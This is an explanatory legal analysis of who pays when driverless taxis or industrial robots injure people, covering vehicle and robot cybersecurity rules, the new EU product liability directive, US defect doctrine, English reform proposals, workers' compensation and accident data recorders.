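UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to protect software updates against tampering, check whether each one affects safety or the vehicle's approval, and tell the user about it. If an update fails partway, the vehicle must return to the previous version or go into a safe state. The manufacturer must also record which software versions belong to each approved type. These records would help the cyclist whom the taxi hit the day after an update, because they should show what the developer changed and how it assessed the change. An update with a valid digital signature can still be unsafe, because the signature only proves who sent it.

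### Security rules for factories

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Different parts apply to the component manufacturer, the integrator and the plant operator, which roughly matches how work on a robot cell is divided. Engineers divide the plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and control the connections between them. For example, a robot's safety controller should be in a separate zone from the office printers.

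Each zone has a target security level based on the attacker it must withstand. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means. Level 3 protects against attackers with specialist knowledge and moderate resources, and level 4 against those with extensive resources. These levels are separate from the performance levels for safety functions. A gate's safety function can have a very low rate of random failures and still rely on a controller that anyone with the factory password can reprogram.

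The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added a requirement that robot makers and integrators consider whether unauthorised access could lead to an injury and, if so, protect against it. The EU's Machinery Regulation will make similar duties compulsory from 20 January 2027. Control systems must withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. The machine must also collect evidence of legitimate or illegitimate changes to safety-critical software, and manufacturers must make it possible to trace which versions of the safety software were installed over the previous five years. These records could help a court decide whether a robot arm moved because of an attack, a bad update or a technician's own change.

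### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software and a data connection, including industrial robots, but not cars that fall under the EU's vehicle approval rules. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, even for products already in use, and the rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, as Freshfields explains.

A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a weakness in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Under rules from the European Union (2026), the national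 team may delay passing a notification to other countries for as long as strictly necessary.

A laboratory demonstration alone does not start the 24-hour reporting period, because nobody has exploited the weakness maliciously. Unitree would not have had to send an early warning merely because researchers had taken over their own robots. But after a malicious attack, the early warning will establish a date by which the manufacturer knew of the weakness. That date could matter a great deal to a technician whom the robot injures three months later, if his lawyer can obtain the report.

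### An exploited weakness under the EU directive

The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Courts must consider safety-related security requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. According to the directive's introductory notes, a security weakness alone can make a product defective.

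Suppose an attacker uses a known weakness to steer a taxi into a cyclist. If the cyclist shows that the taxi broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, the court presumes that the taxi was defective, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. A rule about the taxi's steering commands would count, but one about the privacy of passengers' data probably would not.

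Under Article 13 of the EU product liability directive, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person is not reduced because a third party's act also contributed to the harm. The Council of the European Union's text of the directive gives the example of someone exploiting a security weakness. The manufacturer may still have a claim against the attacker under national law, but the attacker may be in another country, unable to pay or unknown.

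A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect is a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe and supplying them was within its control. The directive does not require anyone to provide updates. That duty comes from other laws. Recital 31, in the introduction to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, notes that a failure to provide security updates could lead to liability under the directive.

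Businesses get much less from these rules. The directive compensates only individuals, and it excludes property used solely for work. If ransomware stops a factory's robots and nobody is hurt, the owner has to rely on contracts, other national law, or insurance if the policy has no cyber exclusion.

### Late patches and refused updates

Negligence remains important in the United States, for older products in the EU, and for businesses that cannot use the directive. In a negligence case, the court asks whether a reasonable company would have fixed the weakness sooner. If someone had used the Jeep weakness to cause a crash in June 2015, the injured person could have shown that the company had known of the problem for 17 months and had been fixing it in new cars for 11. The company could have replied that it knew of no attacks outside research and needed time to test an update for older models.

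Testing is a legitimate reason to delay a security patch. A hurried patch could change how a driverless taxi brakes, much as one of Waymo's updates caused its taxis to pass stopped school buses. But a company that needs a month for testing can often reduce the danger in the meantime by closing a connection, as Sprint did, or by taking the vehicles off the road.

The European Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, published in July 2026 but not yet formally adopted, suggests how a court might weigh these points. According to Freshfields, a manufacturer may delay a fix after comparing the danger with a genuine reason for waiting, such as the harm from shutting down a critical system. Cost, commercial strategy and the company's willingness to take risks are not enough on their own. The EU's cybersecurity agency advises companies to record each decision, the reasons for it, the person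 responsible and a review date. Such a record could help a careful company defend itself, but it could also be used as evidence against a company that repeatedly postponed the review.

An owner may have sensible reasons to refuse an update, since it could stop production and the integrator might have to test the cell again. But the directive allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation to an injured owner who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm. An owner who never received a clear notice may not have been negligent.

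The harder case is the technician whose employer refused the update. He did nothing wrong, and his employer's failure to act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to him. If the controller was defective when the manufacturer sold it, he should recover in full from the manufacturer, which could then seek a contribution from the employer if national law allows. If the controller was safe enough at the time of sale and became unsafe only because attackers learned new methods, the manufacturer has a better defence. It supplied the patch, and the Council's text lists an owner's failure to install one as an example of something beyond the manufacturer's control. Courts have not yet had to distinguish these two situations. Robotaxi companies mostly avoid the problem because they install their own updates. Britain has a special insurance rule for owners of automated cars who fail to install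 an update.

### Whether a crime breaks the chain of causation

When Fiat Chrysler announced the Jeep recall, FCA US's *Statement* (2015) described unauthorised remote manipulation of a vehicle as "criminal action". This points to an old defence, since courts have often held that a stranger's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation between a careless act and the harm. A locksmith, for example, does not usually have to pay for what a burglar steals. The attacker is far more blameworthy than the manufacturer, which cannot stop people from committing crimes. The manufacturer also cannot build a perfectly secure machine, as one of the researchers who took over the Unitree robots acknowledges. If it had to pay for every attack, its liability would depend on the skill and malice of strangers.

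English law gives this argument some support. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), the House of Lords decided that the owners of an empty cinema were not liable when vandals started a fire that spread to neighbouring buildings. The owners did not know that people had been lighting fires there, so the case is less useful to a manufacturer that has received a report of the weakness.

A manufacturer may be liable for harm caused by a hacker because protection against attack is part of what it had to design. Similarly, a locksmith may well be liable for a burglary if every lock he sells opens with the same key. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American court decisions, a third party's crime does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct negligent. A manufacturer that follows ISO/SAE 21434 will also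 have listed the likely attacks itself, so it would find it hard to argue in court that nobody could have expected one of them.

The reply is convincing for a weakness that the manufacturer knew about or should have found, such as a default password on a safety controller. It is much weaker for an attack by a foreign intelligence service that spent two years looking for a way in. For products under the new EU directive, the dispute will mostly be about whether the product was defective, because if it was, the attacker's crime no longer reduces the manufacturer's liability. The court will have to decide how much security the public is entitled to expect, and the levels in IEC 62443 offer a practical way to frame that question. A manufacturer will struggle to argue that a robot was safe enough if an attacker using simple means could switch off its emergency stop.

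## When software counts as a defective product

A court that decides how safe the public may expect a driverless taxi to be must also decide how well the taxi should drive. In the United States, state law mostly governs this question, so an injured cyclist's chance of winning a claim depends partly on where the taxi hit her. The European Union has a new directive that expressly covers software, while English law still relies on a statute from 1987.

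Suppose the recordings show that the taxi's perception model classified the cyclist as a pedestrian standing on the pavement. The software therefore predicted that she would stay where she was, and the taxi turned across her path.

### Proving a defect in the United States

American courts have often hesitated to treat software sold on its own as a product. They hesitate less over software in a car, and The National Law Review reports that they increasingly treat the automated driving system (ADS) itself as the product. Robotaxis raise another problem, because strict liability traditionally applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, and a company that builds and keeps its own taxis sells only rides. It could argue that the cyclist must prove negligence. She would have a simpler case against a separate developer that had supplied the ADS to the operator.

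The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary that many courts follow, distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect, typically something like a cracked brake disc, if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. Software fits this category poorly because every copy is identical. If a programmer wrote "or" where the design had "and", a lawyer could argue that the program departs from its design, but a court might well treat the finished code as the design. If a vision model misidentifies a cyclist, the error is even harder to classify as a manufacturing defect, because nobody specified how the model should respond to each image.

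She would therefore probably argue that the design was defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. California's Supreme Court limited this test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. Jurors know without an engineer's help that a car should not explode at a traffic light, but they need that help to judge how its frame should bend in a particular collision.

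The cyclist's lawyer would say that everyone expects a car not to turn and hit a bicycle that is in plain view beside it. The developer would reply that ordinary people do not know how accurate a perception model can be. The lawyer has the better argument here, because jurors can judge the turn without understanding the model. If the cyclist had swerved out from behind a lorry half a second before the collision, the jurors' everyday experience would help them much less.

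Courts in many states instead ask whether the design's risks outweighed its benefits, and often require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The obvious alternative in her case is the software the taxi was running two days earlier. If a rerun shows that the old version would have waited for her, she has a working alternative that cost nothing to develop. But a court also considers whether the alternative would have created other dangers. The table gives invented injury figures for three versions.

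| Injuries per 100 million miles | Cyclists | Other people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| New version | 14 | 40 | 54 |
| New version with the old handling of cyclists | 10 | 41 | 51 |

The developer could defend the new version on the ground that it injures fewer people overall than the old one. That defence fails if engineers could have built the third version at reasonable cost before the accident. The claimant's expert would have to show that the two parts work together, which is hard without the developer's code and simulator. The reasonable alternative design test therefore favours whoever holds the software, unless the court orders the developer to share it.

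Failure to warn is a weaker claim for her. Warning passengers that the taxi sometimes misses bicycles would not have protected someone outside it. She would have to argue that the developer should have warned the operator, and that the operator would then have kept the taxis away from that junction. Warnings matter more at Level 2, where the driver can act on them, and they were part of the case in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025).

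The malfunction doctrine lets a court infer a defect without identifying it. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and the evidence must show that it was not solely the result of other causes. If the steering of a week-old car fails on a straight road, the owner does not have to prove which part broke. A driverless taxi removes the most common alternative explanation, a mistake by the driver. The developer could still blame a cyclist, or argue that nothing malfunctioned because the software ran as written. The second argument is unconvincing because the *Restatement* refers to a product's failure to perform its "manifestly intended function", which for a driverless taxi includes turning without hitting people. But courts have mostly applied the doctrine to more obvious breakdowns, and a judge may be reluctant to extend it to a difficult judgement by software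 at a crowded junction.

### Federal compliance and voluntary standards

Federal vehicle safety law expressly provides that a maker can comply with its standards and still be liable under ordinary injury law. The standards are minimum requirements, so a car can meet all of them and still have a dangerous fault that none of them covers. However, federal law sometimes blocks a suit. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim over a missing airbag because the regulator had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it allowed a claim over a lap belt because giving carmakers a choice of belt type was not an important aim of the regulation.

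The developer of a driverless taxi could hardly rely on *Geier* while there is no federal standard for how an ADS must drive. The same gap weakens a defence that some states provide. In Texas, for example, a maker that met a federal standard covering the risk in question is presumed not liable, though the injured person can rebut this. Meeting a headlamp standard would not create that presumption if the injury happened because the ADS misread a cyclist.

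The National Law Review explains that the SELF DRIVE Act, which passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11, would not create new liability rules or protect compliant manufacturers from lawsuits. The bill would require detailed safety cases, which an injured person's lawyer would ask for.

An expert witness usually introduces voluntary standards such as UL 4600 or ISO 10218 at trial, explaining what the standard recommends and whether the company did it. In a negligence case, following the standard suggests reasonable care but does not prove it. A federal appeals court gave the classic reason in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugs without working radios to receive storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

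Strict liability makes the question harder, because the maker's care is supposed to be irrelevant. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that excluded evidence of a scaffold maker's compliance with industry standards. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), California's Supreme Court allowed a maker to use industry practice as evidence of a design's risks and benefits, but not simply to show that it did what everyone else did. A company may therefore spend heavily on a safety case that helps it in one state but is inadmissible in another. The tests behind the safety case are likely to be more useful in court than the certificate, because they are evidence of how dangerous the design was.

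Failure to follow a standard can be strong evidence for the injured person. If the applicable robot standard calls for a reset button outside the fence and the integrator did not install one, the technician's lawyer can point to a cheap alternative design that the industry recommended.

### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists software as a product in its own right. The cyclist could therefore sue the maker of the taxi, the developer of a defective ADS that the maker had installed, or both. If the developer is outside the EU, the importer is also liable. The definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, and the directive covers products that a company puts into service without selling them, so a robotaxi company that keeps its cars cannot use the American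 argument that it sells only rides.

The directive also covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. If a taxi relies on a company server to choose a safe place to stop, a fault in that server can make the taxi defective. The directive's recitals exclude ordinary internet access from these services, but add that a product may be defective if it cannot stay safe when the connection fails. This could matter after a stoppage like the one in Wuhan.

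A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, recalls, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. It normally judges the product's safety as of when the maker put it on the market. If the maker keeps control after that, the court judges it as of when that control ends. The ability to supply updates counts as control, so a taxi that receives new software every few weeks may stay under its maker's control for its whole working life.

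The developer cannot argue that the taxi was safe when it left the factory, because the defence for defects that arise after sale does not cover an update within the maker's control. Article 7 does give the developer some protection. Under it, the release of a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective, so a fix released the week after the accident would not be enough to prove her case.

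In a factory, the exclusion of property used solely for work leaves large losses uncovered. Suppose a robot arm breaks the technician's shoulder and then wrecks a press worth €200,000. The technician can claim under the directive, but the factory cannot claim for the press or the lost production. Even a self-employed technician could not recover the cost of tools he uses only at work, though a courier's bicycle would be covered if she also rode it for leisure. Most claims under the directive involving industrial robots will therefore be for personal injury, and compensation for the larger financial losses will depend on sales contracts, which often limit what the supplier must pay.

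Those contracts cannot limit the technician's rights against the maker. The maker can, however, agree to bear a loss it could otherwise have passed to a supplier. If the supplier is a small software company and the maker waives its right to recover from it, the waiver is binding under the directive. The law blog Inside Privacy reports that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out, in Germany's case because the government decided that existing contract law was sufficient.

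### Disclosure and presumptions

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. To get evidence from the developer, she first presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as a witness's account of the turn and her medical records. The court must then require the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form she can understand, because unlabelled sensor readings might satisfy a narrow request for documents and still be useless to her.

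This is a large change in countries where one side in a lawsuit has had little right to see the other's documents. Germany went further than its government first proposed. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that courts there can also order disclosure by outsiders, such as suppliers and market surveillance authorities. The cyclist might obtain a sensor maker's test results this way. An independent expert can examine source code or training data to assess whether it must stay confidential, and only the other parties' lawyers have access to that part of the proceedings. The German parliament rejected a proposal for an express ban on "fishing expeditions", so developers will have to resist broad requests by arguing that they are disproportionate.

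Article 10 contains several presumptions to help the injured person. The last column applies each of them to the cyclist.

| What the court finds | What it presumes | How this could help the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The developer withholds the recording of the turn |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The taxi broke an approval rule on yielding to cyclists |
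| An obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use | Defect | The taxi turned into a cyclist in plain view |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | The model misreads bicycles, and the taxi hit one |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Nobody can explain the model's mistake, but tests show that it often makes it |

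The last presumption is meant for cases like hers. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of complexity and says that a claimant can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how an AI system works. She must still show that a defect is likely. This lower standard helps her more in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, than in countries where courts already decide on the balance of probabilities.

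The developer may rebut any presumption, for example by showing that no driver could have avoided the collision. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the directive does not define "obvious malfunction" or "excessive difficulty". It also reports that Sweden believes the presumptions effectively reverse the burden of proof. That overstates their reach, because the claimant must always prove something before the developer has to respond. But it may be close to the truth for machine learning, where the developer often cannot explain the error either.

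### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development-risk defence, a maker is not liable if it proves that the defect was undiscoverable given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. Proving that the maker itself did not know about the defect is not enough. If the maker can still update the software, the relevant knowledge includes what becomes available while it has that control, so it can lose the defence over time. For example, if a university publishes a method in March that reveals the fault, a maker that has not used it by September will struggle to argue that the fault was undiscoverable.

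Developers and injured people will probably disagree about what must be discoverable. The developer would say that nobody could have predicted the model's mistake about a particular cyclist in particular light. The cyclist's lawyer would reply that everyone in the industry knew perception models sometimes misread cyclists. An English judge accepted reasoning like the lawyer's under the old directive in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), which concerned blood infected with hepatitis C. The defence failed because the risk was known, even though no test could then identify the infected bags. If courts follow that case, the defence will rarely protect companies that use machine learning. However, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the new test as specific to the product and the defect in question.

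Countries may also remove the defence. Finland will continue to do without it, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering. Jones Day notes that Sweden and Germany defended it partly as a way to keep insurance prices predictable. In Finland, the manufacturer of a driverless taxi will not have this protection if a fault was new to science.

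### The start of the new rules

EU countries had to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. At least five had adopted their laws by early December. In August, Reed Smith listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so. Germany published its act on 27 October, and Latvia's parliament passed a law two days later, according to the Saeima's *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*. The Netherlands and Slovakia had been on course to finish in the autumn.

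Other countries were late to put the directive into law. Januschewsky complained on his blog, in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament as of 4 December. Ireland had not published a draft by then either, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline. Delay can disadvantage injured people, because a directive does not normally bind private companies until a country has put it into law. An Austrian court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and someone who still lost might have a claim against the state.

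National versions of the directive also differ. Finland and Sweden propose to help claimants whose difficulties in proving their case are less than "excessive". Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this, since it generally forbids stricter or more lenient national rules. Until the EU's Court of Justice decides, a claim over the same accident may be easier to prove in Sweden than in Germany.

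Products placed on the market before 9 December 2026 remain under the 1985 directive, which also imposes strict liability but has no disclosure rules or comparable presumptions. Robot arms can work for decades, so many accidents in the 2030s will still fall under the old law. However, Jones Day says that a later update or substantial modification may bring an older product under the new rules. The argument is straightforward for a standalone update, because software is now a product and the developer supplied the update after the deadline. But a developer might reply that a small patch is only part of the older product, and no court has decided the point.

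An injured person has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was responsible, and generally no more than ten years from when the product went on the market. A substantial modification, but not a minor one, starts a new ten-year period. The ten-year limit becomes 25 years for an injury that takes years to appear.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

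The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped injured people obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, prove that a company's fault led to the system's harmful output. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was sufficient.

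The withdrawal makes little difference to the cyclist's claim against the maker, because the product liability directive gives her similar help without requiring proof of fault. It matters more for a claim against an operator that is not a manufacturer, such as one that ignored a warning to keep its taxis off a flooded road.

### English law and the Law Commission's proposals

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers in Great Britain strictly liable if a product is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) notes that the Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", including a product that forms part of another. A taxi sold with dangerous software is therefore clearly covered. Liability is much less clear if the taxi was safe when the maker supplied it and an update sent over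 the mobile network made it dangerous. The maker could argue that the defect did not exist at the time of supply, and the developer could argue that the update was not goods. An injured cyclist could still sue for negligence.

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, opened its *Product liability* consultation, which runs until 14 January 2027, on 8 October 2026. It provisionally proposes treating software and AI systems as products and downloads as a form of supply. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and the government need not accept its recommendations. Northern Ireland, by contrast, had to implement the EU directive by the December deadline but had made no significant progress by September, according to Eversheds Sutherland.

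The Law Commission would also give courts more guidance on what makes a product defective. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) lists seven principles, any one of which would be enough to establish a defect. Under one, a product is defective if the maker could reasonably have removed or reduced the danger without losing the product's benefits, much like the American test of a reasonable alternative design. Under another, it is defective if it was materially more dangerous than other products available at the time with comparable or greater benefits. The cyclist could use that principle to compare the taxi with a competitor's. But a newcomer with a slightly worse safety record than the market leader might then have its product found defective, even if human drivers would have caused the same injuries more often. To avoid that, courts would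 need to apply the word "materially" strictly.

When evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, the defendant could either accept that the product was defective, with damages starting at 50% of the full amount, or try to disprove a presumption of defect. On a cyclist's £80,000 claim, a developer might prefer to pay about £40,000 instead of hiring experts to explain a neural network. The cyclist would get her money sooner but might lose half of it because the developer's technology was hard to understand. The court could adjust the percentage, so the proposal's fairness would depend on how often judges did so.

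### Injured workers and robot makers

In most of the United States, an injured technician cannot sue his employer for negligence. In exchange, workers' compensation pays for his medical treatment and part of his wages, whoever was at fault. The exceptions that let him sue are narrow and usually require something close to an intent to injure. Texas is unusual in letting private employers opt out of the system, and injured workers can sue those that do.

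Workers' compensation normally pays nothing for pain and suffering. A technician with a permanently damaged shoulder therefore has a strong reason to sue the robot maker, the integrator or a component supplier, none of which has the employer's protection from lawsuits. These companies may also pay for the employer's mistakes, because many states prevent them from recovering a share from the employer. In some states the jury can assign part of the blame to the employer even though it is not a party to the suit, which reduces what the other companies owe. Few injuries justify a lawsuit, since at least half of the robot-related claims in the Ohio study cost far less than an engineering expert would.

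The maker of the arm can often defend itself by blaming the installation, since a component supplier is not usually liable just because someone else built a dangerous system around a sound component. If the arm correctly obeyed the integrator's program, the technician has a better case against the integrator. The maker's position is weaker if its own controller allowed the arm to restart with the gate open, or if it helped design the cell.

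In 2017, Wanda Holbrook's husband sued over her death at the Ventra plant in Michigan. His lawsuit named the integrator Prodomax, the robot makers FANUC and Nachi, the welding company Lincoln Electric, and Flex-N-Gate, the plant's parent group. As is usual, it did not name Ventra, her direct employer. The list of defendants shows why fault is hard to assign in such a robot cell, since a different company may have been responsible for each possible cause.

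In 2025 the technician Peter Hinterdobler sued Tesla and FANUC over a 2023 accident at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. He is seeking $51 million and alleges that a robot arm struck him while he was helping to take the machine apart. Tesla will probably rely on workers' compensation as a defense, so the claim against FANUC may be more likely to survive. An arm can fall or spring back when someone removes a motor, without any command from its software, so the dispute may depend on stored energy and warnings. Neither his case nor Holbrook's has produced a leading decision on defective robot software. An earlier claim against a robot's maker did succeed. After a robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979, a jury awarded his family $10 million against the manufacturer.

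Britain has no such bar, so an employee can sue the employer. A 1969 act treats the employer as negligent if a defect in its equipment injures the employee and the defect was the fault of a third party, such as the maker. The technician can recover from his employer without working out which supplier's software failed, but he still has to prove that someone was at fault.

Under the EU directive, an employer that substantially modifies a robot and puts it back into service counts as its manufacturer. Germany, like most American states, protects employers from most injury claims by their workers. But Article 15 of the directive bars national law from excluding a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, so an employer that rewrites a robot's safety program might lose its protection from those claims. No court has yet had to decide this.

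### Three proposals for driverless vehicles

Mark Geistfeld, in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), proposes keeping existing liability law but clarifying what it requires of the ADS. A manufacturer would test the system thoroughly before sale and disclose the vehicle's remaining risk by stating an annual insurance premium based on it. If it did both properly, it would generally not be liable for a crash in which a fully functioning ADS failed to handle the situation. It would still be strictly liable for broken hardware and programming errors. Federal regulators could adopt the same requirements, which would replace fifty state approaches with one.

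The proposal's weak point is testing, because a company that had to demonstrate a death rate half the human one would need about 545 million miles without a death, and an update could make much of that evidence out of date. Even an accurate premium would inform only the buyer, and bystanders such as cyclists never agreed to the risk. Geistfeld answers that manufacturers must give bystanders' safety the same weight as that of the people in the car. Regulators could also use injuries, which provide evidence much sooner than deaths, and insurers could revise the premium each year. These measures make the proposal workable for a large fleet with a long record, but it is hard to defend for a new company, whose first victims would be hurt or killed while its test results were still uncertain.

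*Winning the Imitation Game* (William Widen and Philip Koopman, 2023) proposes basing liability on how the vehicle drives instead of on whether the product is defective. The law would treat the automated driving system as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human driver, and the manufacturer would be liable when the system drove negligently. An injured cyclist could prove her case without the source code, an alternative design or an explanation of the model's error.

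A motorist with thirty years of safe driving still pays damages if he carelessly hits one cyclist. A manufacturer could object to paying for isolated mistakes by a fleet that injures far fewer people than human drivers do, but its good record should already reduce the total damages it pays. It is harder to answer the objection that a human standard is too lenient. A computer with sensors on every side should sometimes avoid a collision that no human could, and the victim of such a collision would get nothing under a human standard. Widen and Koopman would leave product liability available for these cases, though the victim would then face all the technical difficulties that their proposal avoids.

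Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), propose that manufacturers of highly automated vehicles pay for injuries arising from the vehicles' operation, without requiring proof of defect or negligence. Injured people would give up the right to bring ordinary lawsuits against the manufacturers. The system would begin only when such vehicles made up about a quarter of those on the road.

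Manufacturers would then pay for some accidents they could not have prevented, such as a drunk pedestrian stepping out at night. They would raise prices, and some buyers might keep driving older, more dangerous cars. Abraham and Rabin can reply that owners already pay for accidents through their insurance, so a large part of the cost would only move from the premium to the price of the car. A manufacturer that pays for every injury also has a reason to look for improvements that no court would have required. While driverless cars are so far below the threshold, nobody can measure how much the higher price would slow sales.

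The computer driver proposal looks the most useful for the fleets of 2026. A state legislature could adopt it without waiting for a long test record or millions of automated vehicles, and judges already know how to decide whether a driver turned carelessly. It would do little for the technician, because there is no ordinary standard for how a careful human would swing a robot arm. Factory workers in the United States already have something close to Abraham and Rabin's system. The main difference is that the employer pays, even when someone else's software caused the injury.

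## How a software fault is proved after an accident

Disclosure rules help an injured person only if the records still exist when she asks for them. An investigator preserves the machine, extracts its records, identifies the software it was running, reconstructs the scene, replays the events, and tests whether different software would have avoided the harm. Different companies may hold the evidence needed at each step, and losing evidence early on can make the later steps impossible.

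### Preserving the machine

After the taxi hits the cyclist, the operator will want to tow it away, repair it and put it back to work. If the taxi's computers stay on, they may overwrite the accident data, and the next update will replace the software. A repair can also destroy evidence, such as a misaligned camera that might explain the taxi's mistake. The cyclist's lawyer should write immediately to the vehicle maker, the developer of the automated driving system (ADS) and the operator. The letter should ask them to store the taxi untouched, stop updating it, and suspend the routine deletion of its data from their servers.

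If a company loses electronic records it should have kept, a US federal court can take steps to make up for the loss. But the court can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them, so a company that deletes records carelessly may face little penalty. In the EU, where a product can be presumed defective if its developer doesn't disclose evidence, the developer might reply that it cannot disclose records it had already deleted on its normal schedule.

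After an accident in a robot cell, the employer holds most of the evidence and wants to resume production. Resetting the safety controller may clear its list of faults, and an integrator who logs in remotely to check the program may change it. Cutting the power can erase temporary memory, but rescuers have to cut it if the arm could move again. If there is time, someone should photograph the controller's display before the power is cut.

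A battery fire could destroy the only copy of a vehicle's recorded data if the car has not already sent it to a server. *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum WP.29, reports that the group drafting the recorder rules had not agreed on fire-resistant storage.

### What vehicle recorders keep

Most new cars have an event data recorder (EDR), which saves data such as speed, braking and seat belt use for a few seconds around a crash. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) and similar American rules, the recorder saves this data if an airbag goes off or the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds.

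A collision with a cyclist may not meet either condition. If an 1,800 kg taxi hits a cyclist who, with her bicycle, weighs 85 kg, the impact slows the taxi by less than 5%. At 15 mph (24 km/h), that is about 1 km/h. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), written for the British government, warns that EDRs may miss collisions with pedestrians and cyclists for this reason. Under a UN proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a recording would also start when a car's automatic emergency braking system demands braking. But countries would have to keep accepting earlier approvals under the older rules until September 2033.

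A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records the time when someone switches the ADS on or off, when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD), and when the ADS prompts a human to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision or serious fault. Around a collision, it also saves more detailed readings. These include the vehicle's movements and sensor data, according to UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document*.

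In April 2026 the UN group on recorders agreed that UN Regulation No. 185 should require images from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At 20 mph a taxi travels about 63 metres in seven seconds, so the images would probably show it passing the cyclist before turning. Uber's test car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her, which is within the seven seconds but outside the five that an EDR usually covers. The seconds after a collision matter too, because Cruise's taxi dragged a woman after it had stopped.

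| | EDR | DSSAD under Regulation 185 | Developer's full logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a recording | An airbag, or a sudden change in speed | Changes of control, fallback, faults, collisions | Often continuous, though the company decides what to keep |
| Signals | Speed, brakes, accelerator, seat belts, force of the crash | Timed events, plus movement, sensor information and images around a collision | Raw sensor data, detected objects, predictions, planned path, commands, messages from remote staff |
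| Period | Usually 5 seconds before a crash and a fraction of a second after | Images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after; other signals have their own intervals | Up to the whole journey, until the company deletes it |
| Who can read it | Anyone with legal access and the right tool | Authorised parties, through a standard interface | The company, unless it agrees or a court orders otherwise |

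NHTSA decided in December 2024 to lengthen the EDR's record before a crash to 20 seconds in future cars.

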